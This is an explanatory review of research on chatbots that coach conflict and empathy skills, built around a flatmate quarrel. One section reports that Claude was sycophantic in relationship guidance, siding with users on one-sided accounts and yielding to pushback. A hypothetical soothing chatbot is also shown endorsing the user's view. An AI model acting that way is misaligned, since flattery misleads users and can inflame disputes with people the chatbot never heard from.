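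If Hannah types "You only ever think about yourself," GPT-4 first classifies her message as power. It then picks a strategy for Joe's reply based on the conversation so far and writes a line to fit, perhaps a threat to stop paying for the internet. It also scores how likely the exchange is to escalate, from 1 (most likely) to 5 (least likely), and considers earlier scores when writing later replies. Joe starts at 1, so he begins angry and should calm down only after several cooperative messages.

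These extra steps matter because ordinary GPT-4 was a poor opponent. Two of the researchers compared versions of the system without knowing which was which. They found that the plain model gave in too quickly, even when the user had offered nothing. A version with the scores but no choice of strategy kept giving angry replies whatever the user said. They rated the full version best, but they were judging their own system.

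After writing each message, Hannah would see rated alternatives that use other strategies. She could preview Joe's likely reply to any of them, then send her own message or replace it with an alternative. She would also have to name the strategy Joe had just used before the program revealed it. In a test on 100 messages, GPT-4 identified the right strategy 82% of the time on average, but only 66% for interests, the strategy the training most encourages. It mostly confused interests with positive expectations, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

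The researchers recruited 40 people online. Everyone got a four-minute video lecture and a summary sheet, and half also practised with Rehearsal, for up to 25 minutes of training in total. Each person then argued by text with a researcher about an unfamiliar scenario. The researcher didn't know which training the person had received. Participants had no help during the argument and knew they were talking to a real person.

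Those who had practised talked about interests twice as often as the lecture-only group (3.0 times per conversation against 1.5) and made about twice as many proposals (2.9 against 1.5). They used power once on average, compared with 2.9 times in the lecture group, and hardly ever appealed to rights. Shaikh and colleagues summarise this as a 67% drop in competitive strategies and a doubling of cooperative ones, although concessions and positive expectations did not reliably differ. On a quiz about the framework, the practice group averaged 13.8 out of 20 and the lecture group 11.3, a difference that could be due to chance. Practice therefore improved people's behaviour without clearly improving their knowledge of the framework. Better behaviour is the more useful gain for someone like Hannah, who already knows that "selfish" was unfair.

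The comparison group had no practice, so the experiment can't show that a chatbot is better than role-play with a friend. The final argument also closely resembled the training. The researcher opened with a competitive move, retaliated against threats and gave way after repeated cooperation, much as the simulated opponents did. In a real conflict, the other person might still be upset after several cooperative messages.

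People's ratings of themselves moved in the opposite direction to their behaviour. After the argument, both groups rated themselves as less cooperative than they had at the start. Those who had practised also reported more forcing (pushing to get their own way) than the lecture group, even though they made fewer threats. The researchers think training made people better at noticing their own faults. Judged by this questionnaire alone, Rehearsal would have seemed to backfire.

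Training also doesn't make people want to cooperate. Two people who had practised did well on the quiz but mentioned interests only once in the whole argument. One of them explained that the other person had been rude from the start and that they didn't want someone like that to get their way.

### Learning to comfort someone

A much larger trial tested a different skill, responding to someone who is upset. Hannah would need that skill if Joe said her insult had hurt him. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 American adults each had three text conversations of about four minutes with GPT-4o on a platform called Lend an Ear. GPT-4o played someone with a problem, such as losing a job or having a parent diagnosed with cancer, and the participant had to offer support.

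The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups. The control group went straight from one conversation to the next. A second group watched two videos by a communication expert, 92 seconds in total. A third received written feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. The last group had both the videos and the coach.

GPT-4o rated every conversation on six behaviours. Three help people feel heard: encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and showing that one has understood. The other three make people feel less heard: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the person's emotions. The overall score is the first three ratings minus the last three.

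| Condition | Reliably improved | Reliably got worse | Average effect on overall score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.9% | 1.6% | (comparison group) |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% | 0.98 |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 0.4% | 1.26 |

"Reliably improved" means that a person's score rose by more than random variation between conversations would normally explain. By chance alone, about 2.5% of people should improve by that much and about 2.5% should decline by that much, so the control group's figures are roughly what we would expect if nobody had changed. Among people who had only the AI coach, the average score rose substantially, but more than three-quarters did not reliably improve. A four-minute chat is a noisy measure, and many of them may have improved by too little for it to detect in one person.

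The coach improved all six behaviours, but it was not better than the videos at everything. A minute and a half of video reduced unsolicited advice by 0.56 standard deviations and the coach reduced it by 0.57, so people can apparently learn to hold back advice just by being told to. The coach was better than the videos at getting people to do something new, such as asking a follow-up question.

Some evidence suggests that people who learn from a chatbot don't only learn to repeat its phrases. In about a quarter of conversations after coaching, participants reused at least three consecutive words, such as "it sounds like", from an example the coach had suggested, but they almost never copied a whole recommended sentence. Their replies also stayed far more varied than those that AI models wrote for the same task.

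A bigger concern is that the same model coached people and scored them, using the same list of behaviours. Kumar and colleagues checked the scores by asking 150 other people which of two conversations would make someone feel more heard. People chose the higher-scored conversation 93% of the time when the scores differed by 10 points, but only 51% of the time, about chance, when they differed by one point.

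The coach's average effect was 2.9 points. The model the researchers fitted to observers' choices predicts that an observer would prefer the coached conversation 51% of the time if the difference were one point and 65% if it were five, which suggests about 58% for 2.9 points. The researchers themselves give a higher figure, about two-thirds. Coaching made a real difference, but an outsider would often miss it in a single conversation.

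### Feeling empathy and showing it

Lend an Ear also showed that people who feel empathy don't necessarily express it well. Participants answered questionnaires about how empathic they were before the conversations, and their answers explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores for expressing empathy.

They were no better at judging a conversation they had just finished. After their chats, 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. This fits the earlier finding that people's ratings of how well they understand others are a weak indicator of their ability.

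Kumar and colleagues call this the silent empathy effect. They see expressing empathy as a set of conversational moves that people can learn, and think those who lack the moves may care as much as anyone else. Hannah could feel terrible about what she said to Joe and still apologise by describing her own awful night, which would be scored as turning the conversation to herself.

Some of the gap may arise because GPT-4o is a strict judge. The researchers note that recipients tend to be generous and may feel heard as soon as they sense that someone means to comfort them. A friend who knows Hannah would probably give her more credit. The participants also knew that their partner was a program with an invented problem, so the link between feeling and expression could be stronger when a real friend is crying.

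### Is practice enough without feedback?

The control group in Lend an Ear practised as much as everyone else but hardly changed, so practice alone did little. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, with or without AI feedback. Those with feedback asked better questions and got better at reflecting back what patients had said, while those without it became less empathic, by about half a standard deviation.

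The researchers suggest a plausible reason. The simulated patients reacted sceptically to suggestions, and counsellors in both groups learned to make fewer of them. But the patients responded much the same whether or not the counsellor was empathic, so counsellors without feedback may have concluded that empathy made no difference. Similarly, if a simulated Joe softened whether or not Hannah apologised, she could learn that she needn't apologise.

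A smaller study found no advantage for feedback. *FaciliTrain* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice system for practising how to lead a group discussion, with AI playing three participants. In a pilot, six people got AI feedback on their spoken replies and six practised without it. In a new discussion afterwards, both groups used the techniques about equally accurately (0.63 and 0.64 out of 1), and neither group thought its skills had clearly improved. With six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. It also had no group that didn't practise, so the similar scores don't show that practice helped.

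People's comfort with leading a discussion fell after AI feedback and rose after practice without it. Criticism may not have caused the drop, because the feedback group started out much more comfortable (4.33 compared with 3.00) and was still slightly ahead at the end. After seeing both, almost everyone preferred AI feedback to practising alone, although it had not produced better scores.

The newest trial found a similar mismatch between what people like and what they do. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 therapy students for five weeks of a graduate course. The students held spoken sessions with simulated patients whenever they chose. After each session, the program randomly picked one of four review activities. These differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether students reflected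 on the whole session or on particular things they had said. The program made this random choice about seven times per student, so even a small class provided many comparisons.

Students found AI feedback most useful when it was combined with reflection on particular lines. They rated this combination 5.90 out of 7, compared with 4.61 for reflecting on the whole session without feedback. In this activity, they saw their own line beside the AI's alternative and then wrote a revision. They combined the two lines in 10 of 17 cases and accepted the AI's version in five.

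Yet in the session after this favourite activity, students used strong questions less, one of the four skills scored automatically. Louie and colleagues suggest that students were trying out approaches that the scoring didn't cover. The result could also be due to chance, because it only just reached statistical significance and the analysis compared several activities on four skills. The trial is therefore weak evidence that feedback harms anyone. It does provide good evidence that students' enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether they are improving. Because every student practised with the simulated patients, the trial can't show whether the five weeks of practice helped.

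### Tools for autistic people

Many autistic people want help with conversations that others find easy, and human coaching is expensive. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, a small randomised trial by Lynn Koegel and colleagues at Stanford, provides the best evidence on using a chatbot for this purpose. The 30 participants, aged 11 to 35, all had some difficulty responding empathetically. Half used a chatbot called Noora for about four weeks, while the others waited. Dolan (2026) describes the trial in detail in *Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*.

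Noora's exercises are very narrow. It presents a remark, such as a complaint about feeling tired and unable to concentrate, and the user first decides whether it is positive, neutral or negative. The user then replies, and Noora either praises the reply or suggests a better one. Noora draws every opening remark from a pool of 330 that the researchers had checked, according to Stanford University's *AI social coach offers support to people with autism* (2025). The researchers asked people to do ten exercises a day, five days a week.

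Before and after the four weeks, each participant had a 20-minute video conversation with a person, and independent raters scored the recordings. The share of appropriate empathetic responses rose from 17% to 51% in the Noora group and hardly changed in the waiting-list group. Unlike the studies of Rehearsal and Lend an Ear, this one measured skill with a human partner after weeks of practice. But the partner worked for the research team and made emotional remarks of the kind that Noora trains people to answer. And because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the study can't show whether the gain came from the chatbot itself or would have followed any regular practice.

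In a follow-up study, three autistic interns at a hospital used Noora before or after their shifts, and their job coaches slipped emotional remarks into ordinary conversation. All three interns gave more empathetic replies after they started training. Koegel's team started each intern's training at a different time, so another event at the hospital probably doesn't explain the improvement. The conversations didn't involve quarrels, though, and it is much easier to comfort a tired colleague than one who is angry with you.

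*SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) presents a broader tool with far less evidence behind it. Users choose or describe a situation, act it out by voice or text, and get feedback on their tone and wording. After at least one session, 34 autistic adults rated its helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5, and all of them said they would recommend it. About half named problem-solving in social conflicts as a benefit. These figures measure satisfaction, and nobody tested whether the users got better at solving conflicts.

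### Tools for children

*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that places 9- to 11-year-olds in a quarrel. A child joins what looks like a WhatsApp group in which an AI character, Sagi, refuses to invite his friend Reut to a boys-only birthday party. A third character, Lilo, mentors the child with a traffic light, using red to tell the child to stop and notice the effect of a message, yellow to ask for the other side's view, and green to praise a good reply.

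After one session, 28 children felt more able to cope with unpleasant messages, whether aimed at them or at someone else, but no more able to recognise such messages. The study had no comparison group and measured only confidence. In Rehearsal, confidence and behaviour changed in opposite directions.

The children said they felt safe experimenting because nothing they wrote would be held against them. That should encourage them to try things out, but it also removes the consequences that Thao Ha and others think adolescents learn from. The quarrel was also between two other people, so a child who handled it well had practised mediating but not admitting fault. Still, children who get guided practice before a real quarrel might handle it better, much as siblings did in Smith and Ross's experiment after their parents learned to mediate.

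### How realistic is a simulated opponent?

In Lend an Ear, 91% of participants found the problems their partners described realistic, but a conversation about a realistic problem can still seem unnatural. Eight of the 12 people in FaciliTrain's pilot noticed that the simulated speakers all sounded alike, and one said, "this is not how real people talk. This is how ChatGPT talks".

Direct comparisons support that complaint. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of real customers' messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also made fewer accusations. An angry flatmate may well type "whatever" and leave the room, and someone who has practised only with long, polite messages won't have learned how to respond.

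Describing Joe to the chatbot may not fix this. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models, each assigned a personality, argue about an online purchase that had gone wrong, and compared them with people in the same dispute. More agreeable characters got worse deals in all three models, but among people, personality had no reliable link with how good a deal they got. If Hannah tells a chatbot that Joe is easy-going, it may play someone who gives in more than easy-going people really do.

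A practice partner doesn't need to be perfectly realistic to be useful, as a tennis player can learn from a ball machine. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, found both similarities and differences when novice counsellors talked to fellow trainees and to simulated clients. Most of the systems in these studies ran on models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may well be more convincing. Researchers would have to test whether they are convincing in the ways that matter for a quarrel, such as holding a grudge.

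### From practice to one's own relationships

These studies had short follow-ups. Rehearsal and Lend an Ear tested people in the same sitting as the training, so Shaikh and colleagues make no claim about lasting effects. The problem extends beyond conversation tools. In *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis (2026) reviewed 24 randomised trials of AI tools for conditions such as autism and ADHD, including the Noora trial. They found improvements in many skills, but most of the trials lacked long-term monitoring.

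None of the trials tested whether the skills carried over to participants' own close relationships. Kumar and colleagues say that their results apply to strangers, acquaintances and colleagues, and that support between partners or close friends may work differently because it draws on shared history. Rehearsal lets people enter a conflict of their own, but the researchers did not rigorously test that feature. Someone might use every strategy correctly with a stranger and still forget them all in an argument with a partner or close friend.

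The trials show that people can quickly learn specific moves from a chatbot and use them in text or video conversations soon afterwards. Rehearsal's result is the most relevant to conflict, but it comes from 40 people. Lend an Ear has a large enough sample to trust, but it is about comforting people, and its participants never talked to a human. Some of this probably carries over to real quarrels, though I expect the effect to be much smaller than in the tests.

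### Why ordinary chatbot use is different

All of these tools require people to produce their own replies, whereas an ordinary chatbot will usually write the reply if asked. In the Othello experiment by Li and colleagues, the assistant was much more likely to supply the correct move when a player had just asked for a solution. Practice tools are closer to autonomy-oriented help, which leaves people to solve the problem themselves.

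Common Sense Media found that many young people have already used AI to practise conversations. But a general chatbot told to play Joe may behave like the plain GPT-4 in Rehearsal's tests and give in after a message or two. If Hannah then asks how she did, a sycophantic model may respond with high praise. She would be left more confident without having practised the hard part, which is staying calm while Joe refuses to give in.

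The trials also made people do things they tend to skip when left alone. Even therapy students, who had good reason to improve, completed a reflection after only one of the 48 sessions that ended with a prompt to reflect on the whole session. Someone who opens a chatbot while furious with a flatmate seems even less likely to ask for criticism and then try again.

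## Which design choices would help users build skills?

Practice tools help only people who set out to practise. Hannah opens an ordinary chatbot because she is upset, so whether she learns anything depends largely on how its developer designed it to reply.

### One quarrel, two conversations

Suppose the chatbot only soothes. Hannah describes the noise, the exam and what she called Joe. "That sounds exhausting," the chatbot replies. "Anyone would be furious, and you deserve a flatmate who respects you." She adds that Joe blamed her for not reminding him. "Reminding him isn't your job," it says. "It was unfair of him to blame you." When she asks what to say to him, it writes a polished paragraph about boundaries, which she copies and sends.

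The first sentence is harmless, because a night like that is exhausting whoever was at fault. The next one moves from Hannah's feeling to a judgment by implying that Joe doesn't respect her. The chatbot then decides who was right based only on her account, and it writes the message for her, which was the part she most needed to practise. She goes to bed calmer, but she hasn't considered that Joe might have forgotten the date, and she still hasn't apologised.

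Now suppose the chatbot also teaches. "Four hours' sleep before an exam would make most people furious," it says. "Do you want to let it out for a bit, or work out what to do about Joe?" Hannah complains for two more messages and then says she wants to sort it out. The chatbot says it can't tell who was in the wrong because it has heard only her side, and asks whether Joe knew the exam was this morning. She thinks she mentioned it about two weeks ago. It asks what she would like to say to him, in her own words, and she types, "Sorry I called you selfish, but I was exhausted and you knew I had an exam." The chatbot says the apology works up to the word "but", and reminds her that she wasn't sure Joe knew about the exam. She cuts everything from "but" onward and adds a separate request for quiet before exams. Then the chatbot offers to play Joe. The simulated Joe says she could have reminded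 him, and on her second try she answers without an insult. "Only Joe can tell you whether he forgot," the chatbot says. "Would you feel safe talking to him? If so, is tonight or tomorrow better?"

This opening accepts her anger without responding to the insult. It lets her choose between complaining and planning, so she can get comfort first if she wants it. The chatbot admits that it knows only one side, which avoids giving her a verdict to use against Joe, and its question about the date points her to something she can check. It asks her for a draft because finding the words is the skill she would otherwise leave to the chatbot, and it comments on the draft without rewriting it. The rehearsal lets her hear Joe's defence before she hears it from him. The last question sends her back to Joe but also gives her a chance to say that she is afraid of him. If she returned next month after another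 quarrel, the chatbot could start by asking what had worked this time, and offer less help.

The table shows how far researchers have tested each of these choices. A choice counts as tested if researchers compared people who had it with people who didn't, then observed both groups in conversations without help. It counts as partly tested if the experiments with AI tools covered other tasks, measured other outcomes or lacked a comparison group.

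| Design choice | How it might build skill | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the feeling without endorsing the action | Hannah calms down without becoming surer that the insult was fair | Partly tested |
| Admit to knowing only one side | She treats her own account as incomplete | Only proposed |
| Ask for the other person's view | She looks for what Joe knew and wanted | Partly tested |
| Ask for the user's own draft first | She finds the words herself | Partly tested |
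| Offer rehearsal | She practises staying calm when someone answers back | Tested |
| Reduce help over time | She does more of the work in each new quarrel | Only proposed |
| Send the user back to the person concerned | She gets Joe's real reaction and a chance at repair | Partly tested |

### What young adults asked for

Several of these ideas came up in Liu and Ishfaq's design sessions with 17 young adults. Each participant picked two of four difficult situations and spent about five minutes on each, arranging cards on a virtual board. One track was for what people in the user's life should do, and another for what the chatbot should do. The researchers drew two aims, reciprocity and emotional self-efficacy, from the discussions. A chatbot supports reciprocity if it gives people something to take into conversations with others, such as an outline of what they want to say. Emotional self-efficacy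 is the ability to understand and manage one's emotional needs and responses.

For conflicts, participants wanted to vent some of their anger to a chatbot before talking to the other person, then have it help them plan what to say. Many disliked the idea of copying its messages word for word. One said she had learned from its suggestions how to structure disagreements with her family, and now knew that structure by heart.

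One participant in the sessions had to tell her chatbot in advance that advice to get some space would upset her more. She could do this only because she already knew what upset her and could put it into words. People who lack that self-knowledge need the help most and are the least able to ask for it, which is a good argument for making these choices a chatbot's default behaviour.

Nobody built or used the chatbots that participants designed, so the study is evidence about what people say they want. The situations that the researchers gave participants also included part of the answer. In the one about learning to handle emotions, the user wants a chatbot that they will need less over time, so it is unsurprising that participants wanted it to become less involved.

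### Sympathy without a verdict

Liu and Ishfaq recommend that chatbots distinguish between validating someone's emotions and endorsing their interpretation of events. Experiments support parts of this recommendation. Cheng and colleagues found that telling people they were wrong can be about as effective in a warm reply as in a cold one, and Nils and Rimé found that reframing reduced later distress while comfort alone did little. But nobody has tested how people in a real dispute treat the other person after using a chatbot that validates only their feelings.

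The drawback is that people may mistake sympathy for agreement. Cheng and colleagues warned that even neutral replies can be taken as quiet approval, and a sympathetic reply seems even easier to misread. If the chatbot says that anyone would be furious, Hannah may remember it as agreeing with her. Researchers could test this by asking users afterwards whether they think the chatbot took their side.

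If a chatbot admitted that it knew only one side, that might prevent some of this. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants didn't want the chatbot to make the other person "feel like a villain". Another suggested that it offer several interpretations, or ask what the user thinks. A chatbot's verdicts strongly influenced how a third participant, P05, handled arguments. Once, it told him he had crossed a line, and he apologised. On other occasions it agreed with him, and he cited this in the dispute, telling the other person that they could ask the chatbot.

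Having a chatbot say "I've only heard your side" may do little if it then judges who was right. Warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them, and users could learn to skip this admission too. The chatbot would have to act on it, by asking a question or declining to say who was right. Some users would find that evasive, particularly if the other person had plainly behaved badly.

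### How often one developer's chatbot takes sides

The best evidence about real conversations comes from a developer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (April 2026) began with a sample of a million conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April. Keeping only one per user left about 639,000. An automated classifier picked out 37,657 of these in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, leaving out requests for facts or general opinions.

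Health accounted for 27% of these conversations, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. A second classifier measured sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged 9% of all guidance conversations but 25% of those about relationships. Spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%, but relationships produced more sycophantic conversations in total. That works out at roughly 1,100 in the sample, or about a third of all those flagged.

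In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. In others, it helped users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because they asked it to. Hannah's soothing chatbot makes the first kind of mistake.

The researchers found that users disputed what Claude told them in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with this kind of pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral when users push back and it has heard only their side.

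Pushback probably explains little of the difference in sycophancy between relationship conversations and others. If pushback raises the sycophancy rate by nine percentage points and is six points more common in relationship conversations, it would account for only about half a point of the roughly 16-point gap. Pushback might have a stronger effect in relationship conversations, but one-sided stories seem a more likely cause. The classifier also counts giving way under challenge as a sign of sycophancy, so Claude has an extra way to be rated sycophantic when users push back.

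To reduce sycophancy, the researchers collected ways that users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to write scenarios in which an invented user asks for relationship guidance. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each reply followed Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company intends Claude to behave.

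They then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. They gave each new model the earlier part of a conversation, presenting Claude's replies as its own. This makes the test harder, because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

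The halved rate comes from conversations chosen for being difficult, so the 25% rate in ordinary use didn't necessarily fall to 12 or 13%. If some of the chosen failures were Opus 4.6's own, the selection would also make that model look worse by comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say how much the synthetic scenarios contributed, because many things change between models. They also note that Claude's users aren't representative of the population, that the automated graders (copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5) may misclassify conversations, and that transcripts don't show why people asked or what they did afterwards.

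Claude's replies may well have improved, but the study did not measure users' skills. A frank chatbot that decides who should apologise and writes the apology would do well on a test for sycophancy but teach Hannah very little.

Later reports on Claude models add little. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a document describing pre-release tests, that the model handled prompts about user wellbeing much as its predecessors did. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but its table of contents lists no separate test of relationship guidance.

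OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that if someone asks ChatGPT whether to break up with their boyfriend, it should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. The post also describes ChatGPT helping someone prepare for a hard conversation with their boss through practice scenarios or a pep talk. Of those two, only the practice would be likely to build a skill. The post gives no figures on how often ChatGPT behaves as intended, and it treats being prepared for the conversation as the goal, whether or not the user could manage alone next time.

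### Asking what the other person thinks

A chatbot could ask Hannah to imagine the evening from Joe's point of view, but this might only make her surer of a wrong guess. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites research covering 25 experiments, which found that telling people to imagine another person's perspective did not make them more accurate, but getting that person's own account did. The chatbot's question is therefore most useful if it shows Hannah what she doesn't know and gives her something to ask Joe.

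Zhang and colleagues built a tool that collects both partners' accounts of a quarrel. In preparatory interviews, one woman who had used AI after quarrelling with her boyfriend by text complained that when partners consult chatbots separately, the chatbots analyse the quarrel but the couple understand each other no better. Her boyfriend's chatbot had only his account, and she said it made the quarrel seem worse and worse.

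ASIDE replays a couple's text quarrel as a scene with two small cartoon figures. The original messages stay fixed, but a thought bubble above each figure shows an AI-generated guess at what that person felt. Each partner first corrects the guesses about their own feelings, then the guesses about their partner's, without seeing what their partner is writing. They watch the edited scene together only after both have finished. Cards then compare what each person had felt with what their partner thought they felt.

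Ten couples in China tried it on real quarrels that were more than a week old. One woman had taken "let's cool down for a bit" as the start of a long silence, but discovered that her partner had wanted a short pause before carrying on. A chatbot that knew only her side could have suggested this reading but couldn't have confirmed it.

People's confidence that they understood their partner rose from a median of 4.17 to 5.33 out of 7 during the session, and their concern for the partner also rose. Scores for perspective-taking rose less reliably, from 5.00 to 5.75. The questionnaires didn't measure how accurately people understood their partners, and confidence can grow without accuracy. The study also had no comparison group, so an hour of rereading the messages and talking might have helped as much. All the couples were still together and willing to revisit the quarrel, which may not be true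 of Hannah and Joe.

The main drawback of a tool like this is that both people have to agree to use it. Joe isn't speaking to Hannah on the evening of the row, so she can't easily ask him to annotate a cartoon of it. A chatbot that only one of them uses is less informative but always available, and it could at least suggest a joint conversation for later in the week.

### Who writes the first draft?

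If users have to write something before the chatbot helps, they practise deciding what to admit and how to say it. The evidence comes from mathematics, where students whose AI tutor gave hints did better when they later worked alone than students who had used an ordinary chatbot.

An empty box can stop people from starting, though. In ASIDE, the AI writes first, and participants found it much easier to edit its guesses than to write from scratch. Several said that a wrong guess helped them name what they had felt. "People don't know what the right answer is," one explained, "but they know very clearly what is wrong." This suggests a compromise for users who are stuck, in which the chatbot offers a rough draft with an obvious gap, or two drafts that differ in tone, and asks what is wrong with each.

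But people may also accept a draft without much thought. ASIDE's users accepted 65% of the guesses about their own feelings and 69% of those about their partner's unchanged. The guesses may have been good, or agreeing may have been easier than editing. One participant thought the AI made the quarrel sound more severe than it was. An apology draft that overstated Hannah's guilt or anger could do real damage if she sent it unedited.

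### Practising first, then needing less help

Rehearsing a conversation has the strongest evidence of the seven choices, because people trained with Rehearsal or Lend an Ear handled a conversation better without help, at least straight afterwards. The developer of an ordinary chatbot would have to stop the simulated Joe from giving in too easily. Practising would take Hannah time and effort at the end of a bad day, so an offer to practise tomorrow might suit her better.

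Teachers call it scaffolding when they help a learner do something just beyond their ability, then withdraw the help as the learner improves. A chatbot could do this across several quarrels by commenting on Hannah's whole draft the first time, pointing out only the weakest sentence the second time, and later just asking whether she is happy with her draft. One of Liu and Ishfaq's participants compared this to taking off the training wheels.

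Nobody appears to have tested whether a chatbot that reduces its help over time makes people better at handling conflict. In education, a 2017 meta-analysis by Brian Belland and colleagues pooled 144 experiments on computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The help improved learning on average, but adjusting the help over time made no detectable difference. Withdrawing help may matter more for conflict skills, because people can keep asking a chatbot for help indefinitely, whereas a school course ends.

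The chatbot would also need to remember earlier quarrels and judge whether Hannah was improving, which it could easily get wrong. Another of Liu and Ishfaq's participants suggested that a chatbot should stop responding when a user keeps asking the same question. That might break a cycle of reassurance seeking. But someone may keep asking because their partner frightens them every week, and silence would then be a terrible response.

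Companies may not have a commercial incentive to build a chatbot that makes itself less necessary. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, but also that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In describing its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit them. Helping users build skills needn't conflict with having them return, since Hannah could learn to handle quarrels and still use ChatGPT every day for her coursework. But a company that counted only return visits couldn't distinguish a user who had learned something from one who had become dependent.

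### Sending people back to each other

Simply telling people to talk to others may not achieve much. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, encouraging people more often didn't seem to make them socialise more.

More specific prompts might work better. Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, randomly assigned 36 couples to one of three chatbots that guided a conversation between the partners. All three asked a well-known set of increasingly personal questions, and the simplest did nothing else. The second also supported each person individually, for example by offering choices and explaining why it was asking. The most active did this too, and prompted the partners to encourage and validate each other.

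Both of the more supportive versions led people to disclose more. Only the one with prompts for the partners reliably got them to support each other, and only that one made them feel closer. So people seemed to need help with responding to each other as well as with opening up. For Hannah, "talk to Joe" might be less useful than "ask Joe when he realised it was the exam, and let him finish before you answer".

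The experiment was small, and the couples weren't discussing a quarrel. Closeness is also not a skill. The chatbot was present throughout, so it's unclear whether the partners would be as supportive without it. The experiment is still useful evidence that a chatbot can direct attention towards the other person instead of itself.

Liu and Ishfaq recommend letting the user decide whether and how to contact anyone. That seems right even in a mild dispute. Hannah knows whether Joe is more likely to listen after breakfast, and she may have good reasons to want a quiet week first.

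### When a lesson is the wrong response

Coaching has a commercial drawback, because many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them. A chatbot that keeps asking questions could lose Hannah to a competitor that tells her she was right. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping the coaching brief and having the chatbot validate her feelings generously before it raises a doubt.

People may also be too upset at first to use a lesson. In Zhang and colleagues' preparatory interviews, one participant wanted the chatbot to acknowledge their emotion first and introduce the other person's perspective only after they had calmed down. Among the young adults they surveyed who had used AI after a relationship conflict, 64% wanted emotional relief and 56% used it to work out what the other person was doing or thinking. Many people evidently want both, so comfort needn't replace coaching. It is hard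 to judge when to move from one to the other, and in Hannah's second conversation the chatbot solves this by asking her.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, 2026) offers a hypothesis, based on a computer simulation, about how a chatbot's style can harm users. In the simulation, 20 students who had quarrels could consult an AI counsellor with one of six styles. An affirming counsellor left them less self-reliant than having no AI did, but one that redirected them to reality left them more stressed and less happy, possibly because a single reply that feels like a rejection can do lasting harm. However, the students' feelings and self-reliance were only numbers in a program, and another AI model decided how each exchange changed them. The program also raised self-reliance whenever a student handled a worry without AI, so the affirming counsellor's poor result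 is partly built into the rules.

Another objection is that unwanted coaching is paternalistic. Hannah is an adult, and if she wants a message to her landlord or ten minutes of sympathy, a chatbot shouldn't make her practise instead. She may already be good at apologising and just be tired. This is a strong argument against refusing to write messages, but a weaker one against offering to help her write her own. The chatbot could ask once whether she wants that help or a finished message, and remember the answer. Respecting users' choices means accepting that those who always choose the finished message will get no practice.

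AI coaching may be unsuitable for some young people, even if they want it. In *Generative AI and Creative Mediums for Youth's Emotion Regulation*, Yoo, Munoz Lopez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 American clinicians who treat children and adolescents, using a prototype that made pictures and stories to teach emotion management. The clinicians thought such tools could help young people practise coping skills, especially those who are neurodivergent or keep their feelings to themselves. They advised against using the tools with young people who have depression or paranoia, because unpredictable output might reinforce harmful thinking. They also wanted clinicians and caregivers to stay involved. These are expert opinions about a prototype, and young people with depression already use general chatbots without guidance.

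Abuse is the most serious problem, because several choices that help in an ordinary quarrel become dangerous. Suppose Hannah's partner had smashed her phone and told her she had provoked him. Asking how he saw the evening would invite her to make excuses for him. "I've only heard your side" could sound like disbelief, and a suggestion to talk it over tonight could get her hurt. Zhang and colleagues excluded couples with partner violence from their study because revealing both partners' feelings at once could create unacceptable risks. A public chatbot can't screen its users this way, and people don't always describe what is happening to them as abuse.

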